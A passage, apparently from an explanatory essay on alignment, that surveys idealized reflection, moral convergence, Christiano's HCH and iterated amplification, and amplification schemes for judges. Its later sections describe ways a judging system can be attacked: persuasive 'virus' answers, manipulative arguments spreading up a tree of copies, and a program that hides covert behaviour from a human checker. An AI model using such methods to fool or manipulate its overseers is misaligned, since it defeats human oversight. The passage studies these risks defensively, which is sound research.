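Going over the arguments again doesn't change her conclusion. If she thinks the reform is fair, she gives A its full factor of four and B a factor of two, so she gets 2:1 again. If she thinks it is unfair, the same procedure gives 1:2. She has heard the same arguments in both cases. This is *path dependence*, meaning that where reflection ends depends on the order in which arguments and experiences arrive.

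The conditions can also fail separately. A judge who starts at 10:1 in favour ends at 20:1 in either order, and one who starts at 1:10 ends at 1:20. Order makes no difference to either judge, but they never agree. A judge with the opposite habit, who gives full weight only to arguments against her current view, never settles, because reviewing the arguments leaves her at 1:2 whenever she thinks the reform fair and at 2:1 whenever she thinks it unfair.

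Discounting evidence because it conflicts with your current view is a mistake on a factual question, but it may not be on a question of value. Someone who hears A first and accepts that fairness means having the same rule has a reason to care less about unequal outcomes, and so to give B less weight. Developers could average over different orders, but in this case the average is 1:1, which favours neither side, and ten arguments can be put in more than three and a half million orders.

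### Choosing an idealization

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, examines the view that what is valuable for you is whatever an idealized version of you would value. This had been something like his best guess about ethics, but he came to doubt that it could provide a privileged standard, because there are many ways to idealize a person and no neutral way to choose among them.

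He compares people with a robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its goal. We could make the robot better informed and more intelligent, then check the slot to confirm that its goal hadn't changed. People have no such slot, only a tangle of desires, habits and principles. On this view, their values are whatever the idealization produces from that tangle, so there is nothing else to compare the result with.

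Yet some ways of changing a person look like corruption. A novel might contain no falsehoods but regularly turn altruists into egoists. An altruist might call it brainwashing before reading it, but would say afterwards that it had opened their eyes. One possible test for corruption is whether the method would have worked whatever its content. A pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything is suspicious. But the test rejects some influences we accept, since people grow attached to their home towns by a process that would have worked with another town. The test could also pass influences we fear, since the novel might work only because of what it says.

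Full information seems the most neutral idealization. It would correct a person's mistakes about how to get what she wants, but not settle conflicts between things she wants for their own sake. If the facts she has now can't determine what she should want, more facts won't either. Her fully informed self may also value things she can't understand. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny machines. It can't explain the appeal to him, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. He sees no clear way to tell whether this being has discovered something precious or merely turned into an alien.

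Developers could instead ask the person how she wants to be idealized, but she may be torn about that too, and her answer may vary with incidental things like the weather or the last book she read. It's also unclear why her preferences about how to reflect should overrule her other preferences. If her chosen method implied that she should give up something she cherishes, she might reasonably conclude that the method was wrong.

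Asking an idealized judge which idealization she would choose is circular, because her answer depends on how she was idealized. Her approval afterwards also proves little. Someone brainwashed into maximizing paperclips might well call the brainwashing enlightenment, because it led to more paperclips. Adding more checks only raises the question of how many are enough. If ten copies of a person think for a thousand years, with another ten approving every step, we can still ask why we didn't use a hundred copies.

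Choosing an idealization is therefore partly a value judgement. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether the judge should deliberate calmly or in the heat of the moment, and how much weight to give simplicity when it conflicts with intuition. Simple theories may do well in physics because the truth there is often simple, but that is no reason to prefer them in ethics if there is no independent moral truth.

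Carlsmith does allow for partial agreement among idealized selves. Hardly any of his plausible idealized selves would devote their resources to eating bricks, so that would be a mistake even if those selves disagree about what is best. This is useful for training, because a judge could reliably reject whatever nearly every idealization rejects. He concludes that a person should treat idealized selves as advisers and choose which to listen to, and that this choice partly creates the person's values. That is less useful to developers, who need a standard before they can start training.

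### Instinct as a safety check

Instinct might keep reflection from diverging. Wei Dai listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms, but Vladimir Slepnev disagreed. He called reflection "divergent and unsafe" and thought instincts were the safety checks. For example, someone may conclude from a grand theory of society that a whole class of people should be killed to bring about a golden age, but feel instinctively that killing so many people is wrong.

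Wei Dai answered that instincts were formed on a very narrow range of situations and can't be trusted outside it. He asked Slepnev to imagine a game on a very powerful computer that has accidentally evolved a species of seemingly sentient creatures. He asked whether the player may shut it down, and whether saving the game first helps, even if the player never plans to resume it. In other versions of the case, the player can't save the game but could recreate the same creatures from a stored number, or identical creatures are living in other copies of the game, elsewhere in the galaxy or on the same computer. Wei Dai also asked whether the player must prevent the creatures' suffering or give them happier lives than they would naturally have. Leaving the game running isn't a safe answer, because if shutting it down is right, running it wastes resources that could create more value elsewhere.

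Another participant tried to answer using a principle from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who opposes the irreversible destruction of unique knowledge and perspectives. On this view, shutting the game down without saving it is wrong, but saving it first makes this acceptable if someone may eventually resume it. Identical copies are expendable when the resources are needed to preserve something unique.

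Aaronson had argued that deleting a mind is wrong because of what the rest of society loses. Wei Dai replied with a case in which two isolated computers each contain one creature, and the first creature can press a button that blows up the other computer and earns it a small reward. The first creature never had access to the other's knowledge, so it would lose nothing by pressing. If it could read the other's experiences, pressing would be wrong under Aaronson's principle, even if the other was suffering terribly with no end in sight. The participant responded that the principle was only meant to make sense in a range of real situations, not every imaginable one. Wei Dai thought the creatures' experiences should count, but was very unsure of his own answers.

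They were testing principles against cases, as reflective equilibrium requires, but the cases were so strange that their judgements about them were hardly firmer than the principles. In Slepnev's example, by contrast, people have long experience of killing and its consequences, so their horror at mass murder is better evidence than a new theory of society. Instinct can restrain reflection on questions like that one. It helps much less with whether it is wrong to delete one of two identical minds, and an advanced AI could bring its judges many questions of that kind.

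Even on familiar questions, some instincts may not deserve trust. Dale and Saad explain evolutionary debunking arguments with a thought experiment. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief may still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. In debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured attitudes that helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not those attitudes were correct.

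Local versions of the argument apply to particular values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence, and other philosophers have made similar arguments against retribution and against favouring our own species. Global versions apply to all of morality. The most ambitious is that our values are mistaken beyond repair. If that were so, a judge could not reach better values by reflection, because she would have to use the same discredited values to choose them.

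The timing of a debunking argument could matter a good deal. A judge who meets the case against retribution early may drop her retributive intuition and build her principles without it. If she meets it after years of thought, many of her other views may depend on that intuition, and she may reject the argument. Dale and Saad point out that cautious rules for revising beliefs can justify rejecting an argument that threatens a very large number of them at once. Whether any debunking argument works is extremely controversial, and some critics think such arguments would undermine too many other beliefs, but even an unsound argument can change a judge's mind.

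Sharon Street answered her own global argument by denying that moral facts are independent of our attitudes. On this view, evolution could not have led us away from a separate moral truth, because there is none. But if moral facts depend on attitudes that evolution shaped, beings with a different history would have different moral facts, so accepting this answer means giving up on agreement between beings with different histories.

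### What could make people converge

Christiano argued that corrigibility, roughly an AI's willingness to let its overseers correct it, has a *broad basin of attraction*. An AI with slightly wrong values will tend to build successors that share them, but a corrigible AI with a slightly wrong idea of what its overseer wants knows that the overseer would prefer it to have a better one, so its successors should improve. In a follow-up to his post *Morality is Scary*, Wei Dai asked whether human values have a broad basin too. One participant in the discussion guessed that they do if people are appropriately careful. Wei Dai took this to mean that the basin is very thin in some directions and very thick in others. For example, a judge with the wrong figures about builders' health will probably discover the mistake eventually, but a judge who has lost interest in criticism may not.

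In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that people probably won't all converge on the same values, even with superintelligent help. They think today's agreement is weak evidence that people will, because people with very different aims all want health and wealth, which are useful for almost anything. As technology improves, someone who values pleasure may want a life of undifferentiated bliss, which someone who values satisfied preferences may find almost worthless. Social pressure also produces agreement. The Mormon Church had defended polygamy, but in 1890 its president, under pressure from the US government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

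They also point out that people have so far done very little moral reflection. Two people who leave the same spot and walk ten metres in any direction will still be close together, but that is little evidence of where they will be after 100 miles. If each walks straight in a random direction, they will be about 13 metres apart on average after ten metres and about 127 miles apart after 100 miles.

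The walkers drift much less if something pulls them back. Suppose a person's view moves one unit left or right at random, 10,000 times. It typically ends about 100 units from where it started. If the view also moves a tenth of the way back to some fixed point before each step, it typically stays within two or three units of that point. A weak but steady pull is enough to keep the view from drifting far, so the dispute is mainly about whether such a pull exists.

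Moral realists, who believe that there are moral facts independent of our attitudes, can suggest reasons why reflection might lead people to agree. The arguments for the correct view may be better than the arguments for its rivals, and having a good experience may by itself incline someone to believe that it is good. Realists can also answer evolutionary debunking arguments by saying that evolution gave us a general ability to reason, which we can use to discover moral truths even though it evolved for other purposes.

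Forethought accepts that realism makes agreement more likely, but doubts that people would act on the correct view, which might seem alien to most of them. If believing it would make them act against their interests, they may prefer not to learn it. If beliefs don't motivate people that way, they may learn it without changing what they do. Lack of motivation matters less for a judge, who only has to report what she believes. Reluctance to learn the correct view is still a problem, unless the idealization removes it.

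Without moral facts, people could differ on many details. Two people might both conclude that only happiness matters and still disagree about what happiness is, which experiences are best and what kinds of brain should have them. They may also differ in how they reflect, for instance in how much they value consistency. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that humans are unlikely to converge with one another without also converging with aliens or AIs. Shared human preferences are too vague to settle so many details, and anything in the world strong enough to settle them would probably influence other minds too.

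Their argument requires very precise agreement because they assume that only a narrow range of futures achieves most of the possible value. Judging an AI's behaviour usually requires much less. A judge doesn't have to know which experiences are best to score an AI that lied to a pensioner about her savings. The argument is strongest against using an idealized judge to decide what an extremely powerful system should do with the whole future.

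### What happens when people deliberate

Studies of group discussion cover hours or days rather than lifetimes, but they show that discussion can bring members of a group into closer agreement while moving different groups further apart. In an experiment that Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie reported in 2007, small groups from liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions. Views within each group became more alike, but the liberal groups moved further left and the conservative groups further right.

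In deliberative polls, random samples of the public discuss an issue with the help of balanced briefing materials and trained moderators. List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean found in 2013 that this discussion brought people closer to seeing the options as lying along a single line, especially on less prominent issues. Participants might still prefer different points on the line, but majorities are then less likely to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. So good conditions for discussion can make disagreement easier to settle by majority vote without removing it.

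People in a discussion may also come to agree for reasons that have little to do with the arguments. Wei Dai thinks morality is largely a status game, and that people rarely say so because talking about status tends to lower their own. If he is right, a group may converge on the opinions of its most admired members. Comparing groups that never meet would help detect this, since a shared conclusion is more convincing when each group reached it separately.

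### Acting without full agreement

If people's considered values differ, each person has reason to worry about a powerful system that follows someone else's. Carlsmith observes in another essay that thinking about AI risk tends to lead to distrust of more and more agents, including other humans. Compromise would make that distrust less dangerous. Forethought is more hopeful about a future in which only some people converge on the right values and then trade with the rest. For example, people with common-sense values might take the Milky Way, while those who want as much total happiness as possible take the other reachable galaxies. Both groups would get nearly everything they want. A group that values bliss and another that values wisdom could also build one society with plenty of both.

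Trade works less well between people who want to use the same thing in incompatible ways, such as worshippers of different gods. Trade also gives people a reason to make threats. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat a great many unless those who do care hand over resources. On moral views that give more weight to bad outcomes than to good ones, carrying out even a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value.

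A *moral parliament* is a way for a single decision-maker to compromise between rival moral views. Delegates represent the views, usually with more seats for the more credible ones, and vote or bargain over what to do. Dale and Saad favour a parliamentary approach to alignment. The pension judge's parliament could include delegates for both of her possible conclusions, and they might agree to raise the retirement age with an exception for builders.

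But the result depends on the rules. If 60 of 100 delegates want no exceptions, the builders always lose a majority vote, have a 40% chance of an exception if one delegate is drawn at random to decide, and may get one through bargaining in return for something else. Carlsmith says that using the best procedure to settle a dispute about procedures is like telling a group divided over voting systems to vote on the matter using the best system. He grants that the delegates could still agree to reject a rule that makes everybody lose horribly.

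Developers could also avoid irreversible decisions while people continue to reflect. In Wei Dai's game, saving the creatures before shutting the game down keeps more options open than deleting them, but the saved creatures miss whatever life they would have had in the meantime, and storing them uses resources. An AI in training also needs a score for what it does now. Its judge could reward it for choosing the reversible action, but she would have to decide which losses count as reversible.

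One could also stop reflection before it goes too far. Carlsmith trusts an imagined version of himself that can travel anywhere and observe anything but is not much more intelligent than he is. His trust fades as he imagines that version copying and modifying itself and building a civilization. A commenter on his essay suggested reflecting on the questions where one is unsure while protecting one's firmest convictions. People with few firm views have little to lose from open-ended reflection, but people with strong ones may lose something they consider worth fighting for. Stopping early keeps the judge recognisable to the people she represents, but it also leaves in place any error she would have discovered later, which for a slave-owner protecting his firmest convictions might include his support for slavery.

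## A judge assembled from many short consultations

Long reflection may change a judge's values. Christiano proposed HCH as a way to put more thought into a verdict without asking anyone to think for long. The judge gets help from many copies of herself, who each work only briefly.

### The definition

Christiano's *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018) describes a man called Hugh who has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. When Hugh uses it, he is in effect consulting a copy of himself, who can consult further copies. Christiano thought this setup, called HCH, had plenty of problems but was the best way he knew to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely. It is attractive as a definition because it changes only the help available to a real person, so nobody has to decide what full information or an improved character would be.

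The thinking adds up quickly. Suppose each person works for one hour and asks ten sub-questions, and there are six levels of people below the top. Those at the lowest level answer alone. The total is

1 + 10 + 10² + … + 10⁶ = 1,111,111 person-hours,

or about 127 years of thought without a break. Nine-tenths of it happens at the lowest level. If everyone asks all ten sub-questions at once, the final answer takes only seven hours.

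One person who thought for 127 years could build up skills and intuitions, and might end up with very different values. In HCH every copy starts fresh with the original person's values and stops after an hour. Copies can share what they learn only through questions and answers, and the person at the top has an hour to make sense of ten answers that condense everyone else's work. So HCH doesn't reproduce long reflection, but its supporters hope it provides similar benefits.

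A commenter asked Christiano to name the hardest problem that ten levels of people could solve if each person had one day and could ask ten questions. The total comes to about three million years of thought. Christiano guessed that this might be enough to get from knowing no calculus to general relativity, at least if people could pass each other pointers to information. He added that it was hard to know and that most people were less optimistic. The commenter doubted the guess because nobody becomes fluent in calculus in a day.

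### One question, two levels down

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of choosing between two designs for a city's public transit. The person at the top asks one copy to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their costs, and a third to look for risks.

The copy comparing costs asks further copies about construction, maintenance, disruption to the city, and how to weigh present costs against future ones. Suppose they report that a tram line would cost £900 million to build and £20 million a year to maintain, while a bus network would cost £300 million and £50 million a year. Over 30 years, the tram costs £1.5 billion and the buses £1.8 billion. But if the copy advising on timing recommends discounting future costs by 5% a year, the totals become about £1.21 billion and £1.07 billion, which makes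 the buses cheaper.

The discount rate is partly a value judgement, because it depends on how much the city should care about costs that fall on later residents. The person at the top may read only that the buses are cheaper, and never learn that a value judgement two levels down decided the comparison. HCH can therefore give a verdict that she would reject if she saw how her copies had reached it. She can ask them to report such choices, but only if she thinks to.

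### Training a model towards HCH

Nobody can consult a million copies of a person, so Christiano proposed *iterated amplification* to approximate HCH with a trained model. It repeats three steps:

1. A person breaks a question into sub-questions, puts them to the current model, and combines the replies into an answer.
2. Developers train the model to predict the answers that the person gives with this help.
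3. The person uses the improved model to answer harder questions.

At first the model answers at random, so the person can rely only on herself. Once it has learned her answers to simple questions, she can use them to answer slightly harder ones, and the model then learns those answers too. On AXRP, Beth Barnes described how the tree of consultations grows. One model imitates a person doing small tasks, and the next imitates that person working with the first model. Later models imitate deeper trees, although developers only run one step of the division at a time.

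Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy problems, with a hand-written program in place of the person. In one problem, a rule shuffles 64 items, and the model must find where a given item ends up after as many as 63 shuffles. To find an item's place after 20 shuffles, the program asks where it is after ten, then where an item starting there would be after ten more. Amplification solved all five problems almost as quickly as training on correct answers. It needed between 6,000 and 24,000 demonstrations of how to divide a question, while training on correct answers needed tens of millions of them. But the problems were designed to divide neatly, and the researchers acknowledged that the results don't show whether people can divide real ones.

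The model introduces errors when it imitates the person imperfectly, and these errors can build up. Suppose the model is right about 99% of the simplest questions, and each harder answer requires two correct sub-answers and adds its own 1% chance of error. Accuracy falls to 97% one level above the simplest questions and to 53% five levels above them. In the toy problems, accuracy fell only slightly at each level, but a large tree has many places where an error can occur. If all 1,111,111 people in the earlier example had to be right, and each had a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the final answer would be right 33% of the time.

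People can check an answer by asking for it in several ways. In an earlier essay, *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano compares this to computing with unreliable parts, which works if each check removes more errors than it introduces. Taking the majority of several answers would remove many random errors, but not the systematic errors that copies of one person share.

The choice of training questions is another source of error. A model could answer 99.999% of randomly generated questions correctly and still fail on every question anyone cares about, because nearly all random questions are meaningless. Christiano proposes having the model predict which sub-questions people will ask, and drawing the training questions from those predictions.

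### Imitation or approval

In the second step, developers can train the model to imitate the assisted person's answer, or to produce the answer she would rate highest. Hubinger argues that imitation is much safer. With imitation, the loss measures the difference between the model's answer and the answer of a person consulting that same model. Hubinger's definition of outer alignment considers only models with the best possible score. An imitator with no loss answers every question as the person would with its help, which is how Christiano defined HCH. We therefore know that perfect training would produce a model that answers as a tree of human beings would. If they are decent people who follow careful instructions, such as not to run arbitrary programs, Hubinger thinks there is a strong case that the whole tree is trying to do what we want, even if it makes honest mistakes.

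Perfect training for approval is much harder to describe. People in the tree now alternate with models trained to give whatever answer will win the most approval, so the result isn't simply the answer that HCH would like best, and a weakness in human judgement can do damage at every level. The developers could ask the person to write her own answer first and then rate how close the model's answer comes to it. Hubinger doubts that this solves the problem, since reading the model's answer could change how the person thinks about the rating.

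Christiano's intuition was that a version of HCH trained on approval could probably match the full ability of its underlying learning algorithm, but that one trained on prediction probably couldn't.

In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky gives his own reason for valuing exact imitation. Suppose developers reward a system for writing programs that solve a Rubik's Cube. They can easily check that a program solves the cube, but not whether it also does something else, such as secretly using the computer's memory to send phone signals. An exact imitation of a trustworthy programmer wouldn't add that, but an imitation that is only good enough to fool a human observer could add anything the observer can't detect.

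Yudkowsky also thinks exact imitation is harder than superior performance. For example, building a program that beats a historical Go master is easier than building one whose moves a scholar couldn't tell from the master's. An AI able to imitate people exactly would therefore probably be more capable than they are, and its developers would already need a way to trust it. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation wasn't plausible and said his approach didn't depend on it. He hoped instead to have an overseer smarter than the system examine how it reached its decisions. Hubinger's argument describes the model that perfect training would produce, and a model that falls slightly short of that may be much less safe.

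### More than one solution

HCH refers to itself in its own definition, so more than one machine may fit. In *Implementing our considered judgment*, Christiano writes J for a machine that answers questions, and R[J] for the answers he would give after a few days' work with its help. If

J = R[J],

then reflecting with the machine's help doesn't change its answers, and he calls this a reflective equilibrium. A theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer guarantees at least one such J, provided the machine can answer at random.

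Suppose Hugh answers a yes-or-no question by first asking the machine the same question, and the machine says yes with probability p. If he always contradicts it, he says yes with probability 1 − p, which equals p only when p = ½. If he always repeats its answer, every value of p fits, so the definition doesn't determine what HCH would say.

Some solutions would be harmful. Christiano imagined a "virus", an answer that makes whoever reads it give the same answer to their own question. If the machine replied to every question with the virus, and the virus always worked, J would equal R[J]. He considered this extreme case unlikely, partly because people can answer some questions without consulting the machine. When a commenter raised a similar objection to HCH, he agreed that excluding bad solutions would take work, and he wouldn't rely on a training method to find the good one by itself.

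The objection also affects Hubinger's argument, which has to hold for *every* model with the best score, because a model that spread such a virus would have a perfect imitation score. Developers can remove the ambiguity by giving each question a level and letting people ask only questions from lower levels. People at the bottom answer unaided, and everyone else's answers depend on theirs. This stops questions from going in circles, but it limits how far people can pursue a difficult one.

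### Problems that may not divide

HCH is useful only if people can divide hard problems into pieces small enough for one short consultation. This clearly works for some problems. To find out whether White can win a chess position, Hugh can ask about the position after each possible move, and his copies can do the same until they reach checkmate. A mathematician who can't prove a theorem may know that it follows from three smaller results, and can ask a copy to work on each.

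The person also has to be capable of using the help. Christiano observes that a four-year-old's views on political economy wouldn't improve if the child consulted other four-year-olds. He thinks adults probably pass a threshold that young children don't, because adults know to ask how they should approach a question and have time to use the reply. He concedes that if there is no such threshold, the child's failure suggests that our own answers would be wrong too, although they might still be much wiser than what we think now.

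Yudkowsky tested the idea with Hessian-free optimization, a method of training neural networks that nobody can properly understand without calculus. He imagined workers who know only arithmetic, can learn algebra in a day, and then disappear. He couldn't see how any number of them would invent the method, unless they blindly carried out some more intelligent program. Christiano said he would rather settle the matter by experiment, and proposed looking for simple tasks on which the two expected different results.

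Another critic described a scientist who needs a week to absorb everything discovered so far. If a new scientist takes over every week, nobody ever adds anything. Christiano replied that no single person has to absorb it all. Different people can work with different parts of a theory, and he claimed that people can divide any knowledge they can express formally. He was less confident about skills that exist only in a trained expert's brain, which the people in HCH would have to relearn from scratch.

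Ought's *Progress update* (2018) describes a web app for studying how people build on each other's work. Participants take turns working on a question in a shared workspace, each with a strict time limit, such as ten minutes. They don't have to divide the question, so researchers can also use the app to explore other ways of organizing short contributions.

Dividing a problem doesn't have to be efficient to be useful in training. As Christiano and colleagues point out, even if ten copies of a model together do only 10% better than one, the model can learn from their answer. They also expect copies to cooperate more easily than human colleagues, because the copies have no conflicting interests. But one critic who had worked at several startups of about 20 people found that they had plenty of trouble coordinating even though the people mostly shared the same aims.

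### Bad ideas and the need for search

A system made up of good people can still do harm. Yudkowsky compares HCH to a bureaucracy whose staff pass messages around without seeing the whole picture. If the system does something that none of them understands, their good intentions can't guide it. Christiano accepts that a system built from aligned parts may not be aligned. In his view, misalignment comes from particular kinds of optimization, so he wants to start with weak systems that don't perform those kinds of optimization, and combine them without introducing any.

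Bad ideas can spread through the tree even if nobody plans it. Suppose someone near the bottom ignores her task and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and she gives a compelling but mistaken argument. If one in 10,000 people at the lowest level of the earlier example does this, there are 100 such messages, and each has to get past five people to reach the top. If each person passes a message on with probability 10%, the chance that at least one arrives is about 0.1%. If the probability is 90%, about 59 will arrive. A larger tree produces more of these messages, and the most persuasive ones are the most likely to get through. Since everyone is a copy of the same person, an argument that convinces one will probably convince the next.

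Christiano responds to this kind of danger by arguing that people in the tree can examine their own reasoning in far more detail than any real institution could. The designers can also limit what each person reads. But people who check an argument have to read at least part of it, and it may persuade them too.

Problems that need creative insight are harder still. If nobody knows how to divide such a problem, people can generate many possible solutions and ask copies to pick the best. This is again a search for the highest verdict, and *Implementing our considered judgment* acknowledges that it may turn up a persuasive but wrong solution. Training by imitation doesn't avoid this, because a model that imitates people who search this way will reproduce their results.

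Christiano answers that the group evaluating a solution can be much larger than the group that found it, and that evaluation may be easier to divide than invention. If so, the people in HCH could safely search for solutions they couldn't have worked out step by step. If not, they could refuse to search, but then HCH couldn't solve some of the problems developers want it to solve. When he proposed HCH, Christiano recognised that a more guarded person makes the system more likely to reflect her interests, but also less capable. He left open whether a prudent person could make it both capable and likely to reflect her interests.

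## Restricting the judge's time, inputs and context

Persuasive mistakes can spread through HCH, so developers could limit what each copy of the person reads. This would give an attacker fewer ways to manipulate the judge, but it would also leave her with less information to base her judgments on.

Each limit on the judge reduces different risks. A time limit prevents prolonged manipulation and leaves her values little time to drift, but a short message can still manipulate her immediately, and people check less when they are rushed. Limiting message size reduces the number of possible messages, so testers can try a larger share of them in advance. If the judge forgets each question before the next, nobody can manipulate her gradually over several conversations, but she also can't notice repeated attempts. HCH already includes the time limit and the lack of memory.

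Hiding where a message came from stops the judge from deferring to a famous name, but it can also hide a reason for distrust. The pension judge would read figures on builders' health differently if she knew that they came from an insurer with money at stake. Cutting her off from the outside world protects her from manipulators and also prevents her from hearing from builders who might have changed her mind for good reasons.

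### Rare failures and attacks

Christiano distinguishes failures that happen at random from failures that a particular input causes. He suggests that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. Several copies of him could guard against this, because they are unlikely to feel it at the same time. He calls this *reliability amplification*, which means combining people who rarely fail into a group that fails even more rarely.

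In his procedure, three copies discuss a problem and each proposes an action. They then vote on which proposals they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals. If each copy goes bad with probability ε, at least two of the three go bad with probability

3ε² − 2ε³,

which is 0.03% when ε is 1%. Exactly one goes bad in 2.9% of cases, and what happens then depends on the other two. If they always recognise the bad proposal, the overall risk is 0.03%. If they can't tell it from the good ones, the group in effect picks at random and the risk is still 1%.

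Larger groups can do more work, but they have more members who could fail. Suppose a task needs ten people, each of whom fails with probability ε, and a single failure ruins the task. The group then fails with a probability of about 10ε. Voting among three such groups reduces this, at best, to about 3(10ε)², or 300ε², which is less than the original ε only if ε is below 1 in 300. Each time developers repeat the grouping and voting, a system that starts below this threshold becomes more reliable, and one that starts above it becomes less reliable.

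Voting also requires copies of roughly equal ability, since one very clever bad copy could persuade the other two to vote with it. Another problem is that a question may have many acceptable answers. If 99 answers are good and one is bad, and the copies can't tell which is which and choose at random, voting cannot reduce the risk of choosing the bad one below 1%.

An attack affects every copy of the judge in the same way. Even if the copies responded independently and an argument persuaded each one only 90% of the time, it would persuade a majority of three 97% of the time. Christiano uses the term *security amplification* for the harder task of combining people into a group that is more difficult to attack than any of its members.

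More recent methods of combining AI models are forms of reliability amplification. The talk *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* describes a way to combine several models that gives safety guarantees even if an adversary controls some of them, provided most are good. The speaker cannot say where the good models would come from. In *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs*, Watts and Sokol have language models vote on an output and generate a new one until enough of them approve. This works well against independent mistakes. But on a hard question, one draft in 100 might be right and another one in 100 might be wrong in a way that fools every checker. If the checkers reject everything else, half of the drafts that pass are wrong, however many checkers vote.

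### Breaking an attack into harmless pieces

Christiano hopes that security amplification can work by having people handle only small pieces of a message, so that they never encounter the attack inside it. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the complexity of questions too simple to divide. If k₀ is less than k_A, a group can divide every dangerous question into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Any attack on the group then has to be more complex than an attack on one person, and a group made of such groups should be harder still to attack.

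For this to work, the pieces have to be simpler than the whole. Christiano suggested a measure of complexity, though he was sure that a better one would replace it. Imagine someone who makes up questions at random by many different methods, and let μ(Q) be the probability that she produces question Q. The complexity of Q is −log₂ μ(Q), so common questions are simple and rare ones complex. Half the time, her method is to make up a question and then take one of the N sub-questions that come up in answering it. For any sub-question Q′, therefore,

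μ(Q′) ≥ Σ μ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers every question Qᵢ that leads to Q′.

Q′ is therefore simpler than the question Q it came from whenever Q makes up less than 1/(2N) of that sum. With 16 sub-questions per question, someone who saw only Q′ should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing Q. "When did this happen?" passes easily, because many questions about causes and consequences lead to it. "Can a builder with a ruined back work until 68?" probably fails, because a reader can tell from it that somebody is considering a pension reform. The measure therefore favours sub-questions whose purpose is hard to guess, but people often need to know a question's purpose to answer it well.

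Dividing the judging among a group may not stop every attack. An argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive contains no dangerous phrase, and somebody has to decide whether it is sound. Christiano suggested reviewing how the group evaluated the argument without reading the argument itself, for example by asking whether a conclusion followed from two premises that the reviewer can't see. He acknowledged that an argument might pass this review, then a review of the review, and so on. He doubted that such an argument should be called an attack, since people would endorse being persuaded by it at every level. That is reasonable if people's endorsement defines what is right, but if it only measures what is right, every level could make the same mistake. He later added that the procedure he had in mind could not work on its own, though he still found the basic approach plausible.

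### The low-bandwidth judge

In most descriptions of HCH, each person has between 15 minutes and a day, and can read as much of the material as the time allows. Saunders (2018), in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, calls this a high-bandwidth judge and points out that Christiano's discussion of security requires a low-bandwidth judge, who may see only inputs from a small finite set. This limit applies to both the question she receives and the answers her copies send back.

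The judge can still work on long documents by passing them along unread, as if in sealed envelopes. Her question might read "Which is longer, [1] or [2]?", where each number stands for an envelope. She can open an envelope if what she then sees is within the limit, or send it to another copy of herself with an instruction. That copy may open it and find a few words and more envelopes.

Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ inputs would be safe and a set of 10³⁰ unsafe, and was unsure about sizes in between. Most of the conversions below come from Saunders:

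| Kind of input | 10⁸ possibilities | 10³⁰ possibilities |
|---|---|---|
| Binary digits | 27 | 100 |
| Any words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Words of typical English | 10 | 38 |
| Lowercase letters in any order | 5 | 20 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |

Typical English allows more words because each word is partly predictable from the others.

The lower guess is based on how many questions people could test. Someone working full-time who tries a new question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 a year, so ten people would need 50 years to try 10⁸. Christiano thought they would find attacks between 10 and 1,000 times as often if they looked for suspicious questions instead of random ones, which would cut the 50 years to between five years and 18 days. At the original rate, 10³⁰ questions would take the same ten people 5 × 10²³ years. Such a search would find phrases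 that make a judge behave strangely, but it would miss a subtly wrong answer if the testers make the same mistake.

The upper guess fits what we know about persuasion, since the debaters studied by Hackenburg and colleagues changed people's views with messages only somewhat longer than 38 words.

Saunders points out that because the set of possible inputs is finite, developers could record the judge's response to each one and replace her with the resulting table. Anyone who doubts that many copies of such a table could do a task should therefore doubt that low-bandwidth judges could do it. Any wisdom the system has must come from how its parts are combined, because no single part can contain much.

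### One sentence in pieces

Suppose the system has to translate "The lawyer dropped the case on the stairs" into French, and each copy may see only two words of the sentence at a time. The procedure below follows a sketch that Christiano gave Wei Dai.

1. The copy at the top sees "Translate [1]", with the sentence in the envelope. She sends [1] to another copy to find its meaning, and will send the meaning, also unseen, to someone who can express it in French.
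2. The copy looking for the meaning has the list of words divided in two at each possible place, and asks what each part could mean.
3. Near the bottom, a copy who sees "case" lists a lawsuit, a container and an instance. Another who sees "dropped" lists letting something fall and giving something up.
4. Copies further up combine these meanings and rank the combinations. For "dropped the case", giving up a lawsuit comes first. When someone adds "on the stairs", letting a container fall becomes more likely.

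Suppose several people translate a sentence about a lawyer who left his case on a staircase into French, and each sees only part of the sentence. If anyone rules out the "container" meaning of "case" too early, the translation will say that the lawyer abandoned a lawsuit there, and nobody will see enough of the sentence to notice the mistake.

The work also grows quickly with sentence length. Working through every way of dividing n words takes 3ⁿ⁻¹ questions about meaning, which is 2,187 for these eight words and more than a billion for 20. The system can avoid most of this by storing the answer for each stretch of consecutive words, since this sentence has only 36 such stretches and a 20-word sentence has 210. But a stored answer doesn't take into account the words around the phrase, so other copies have to add that context later.

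### What the judge loses

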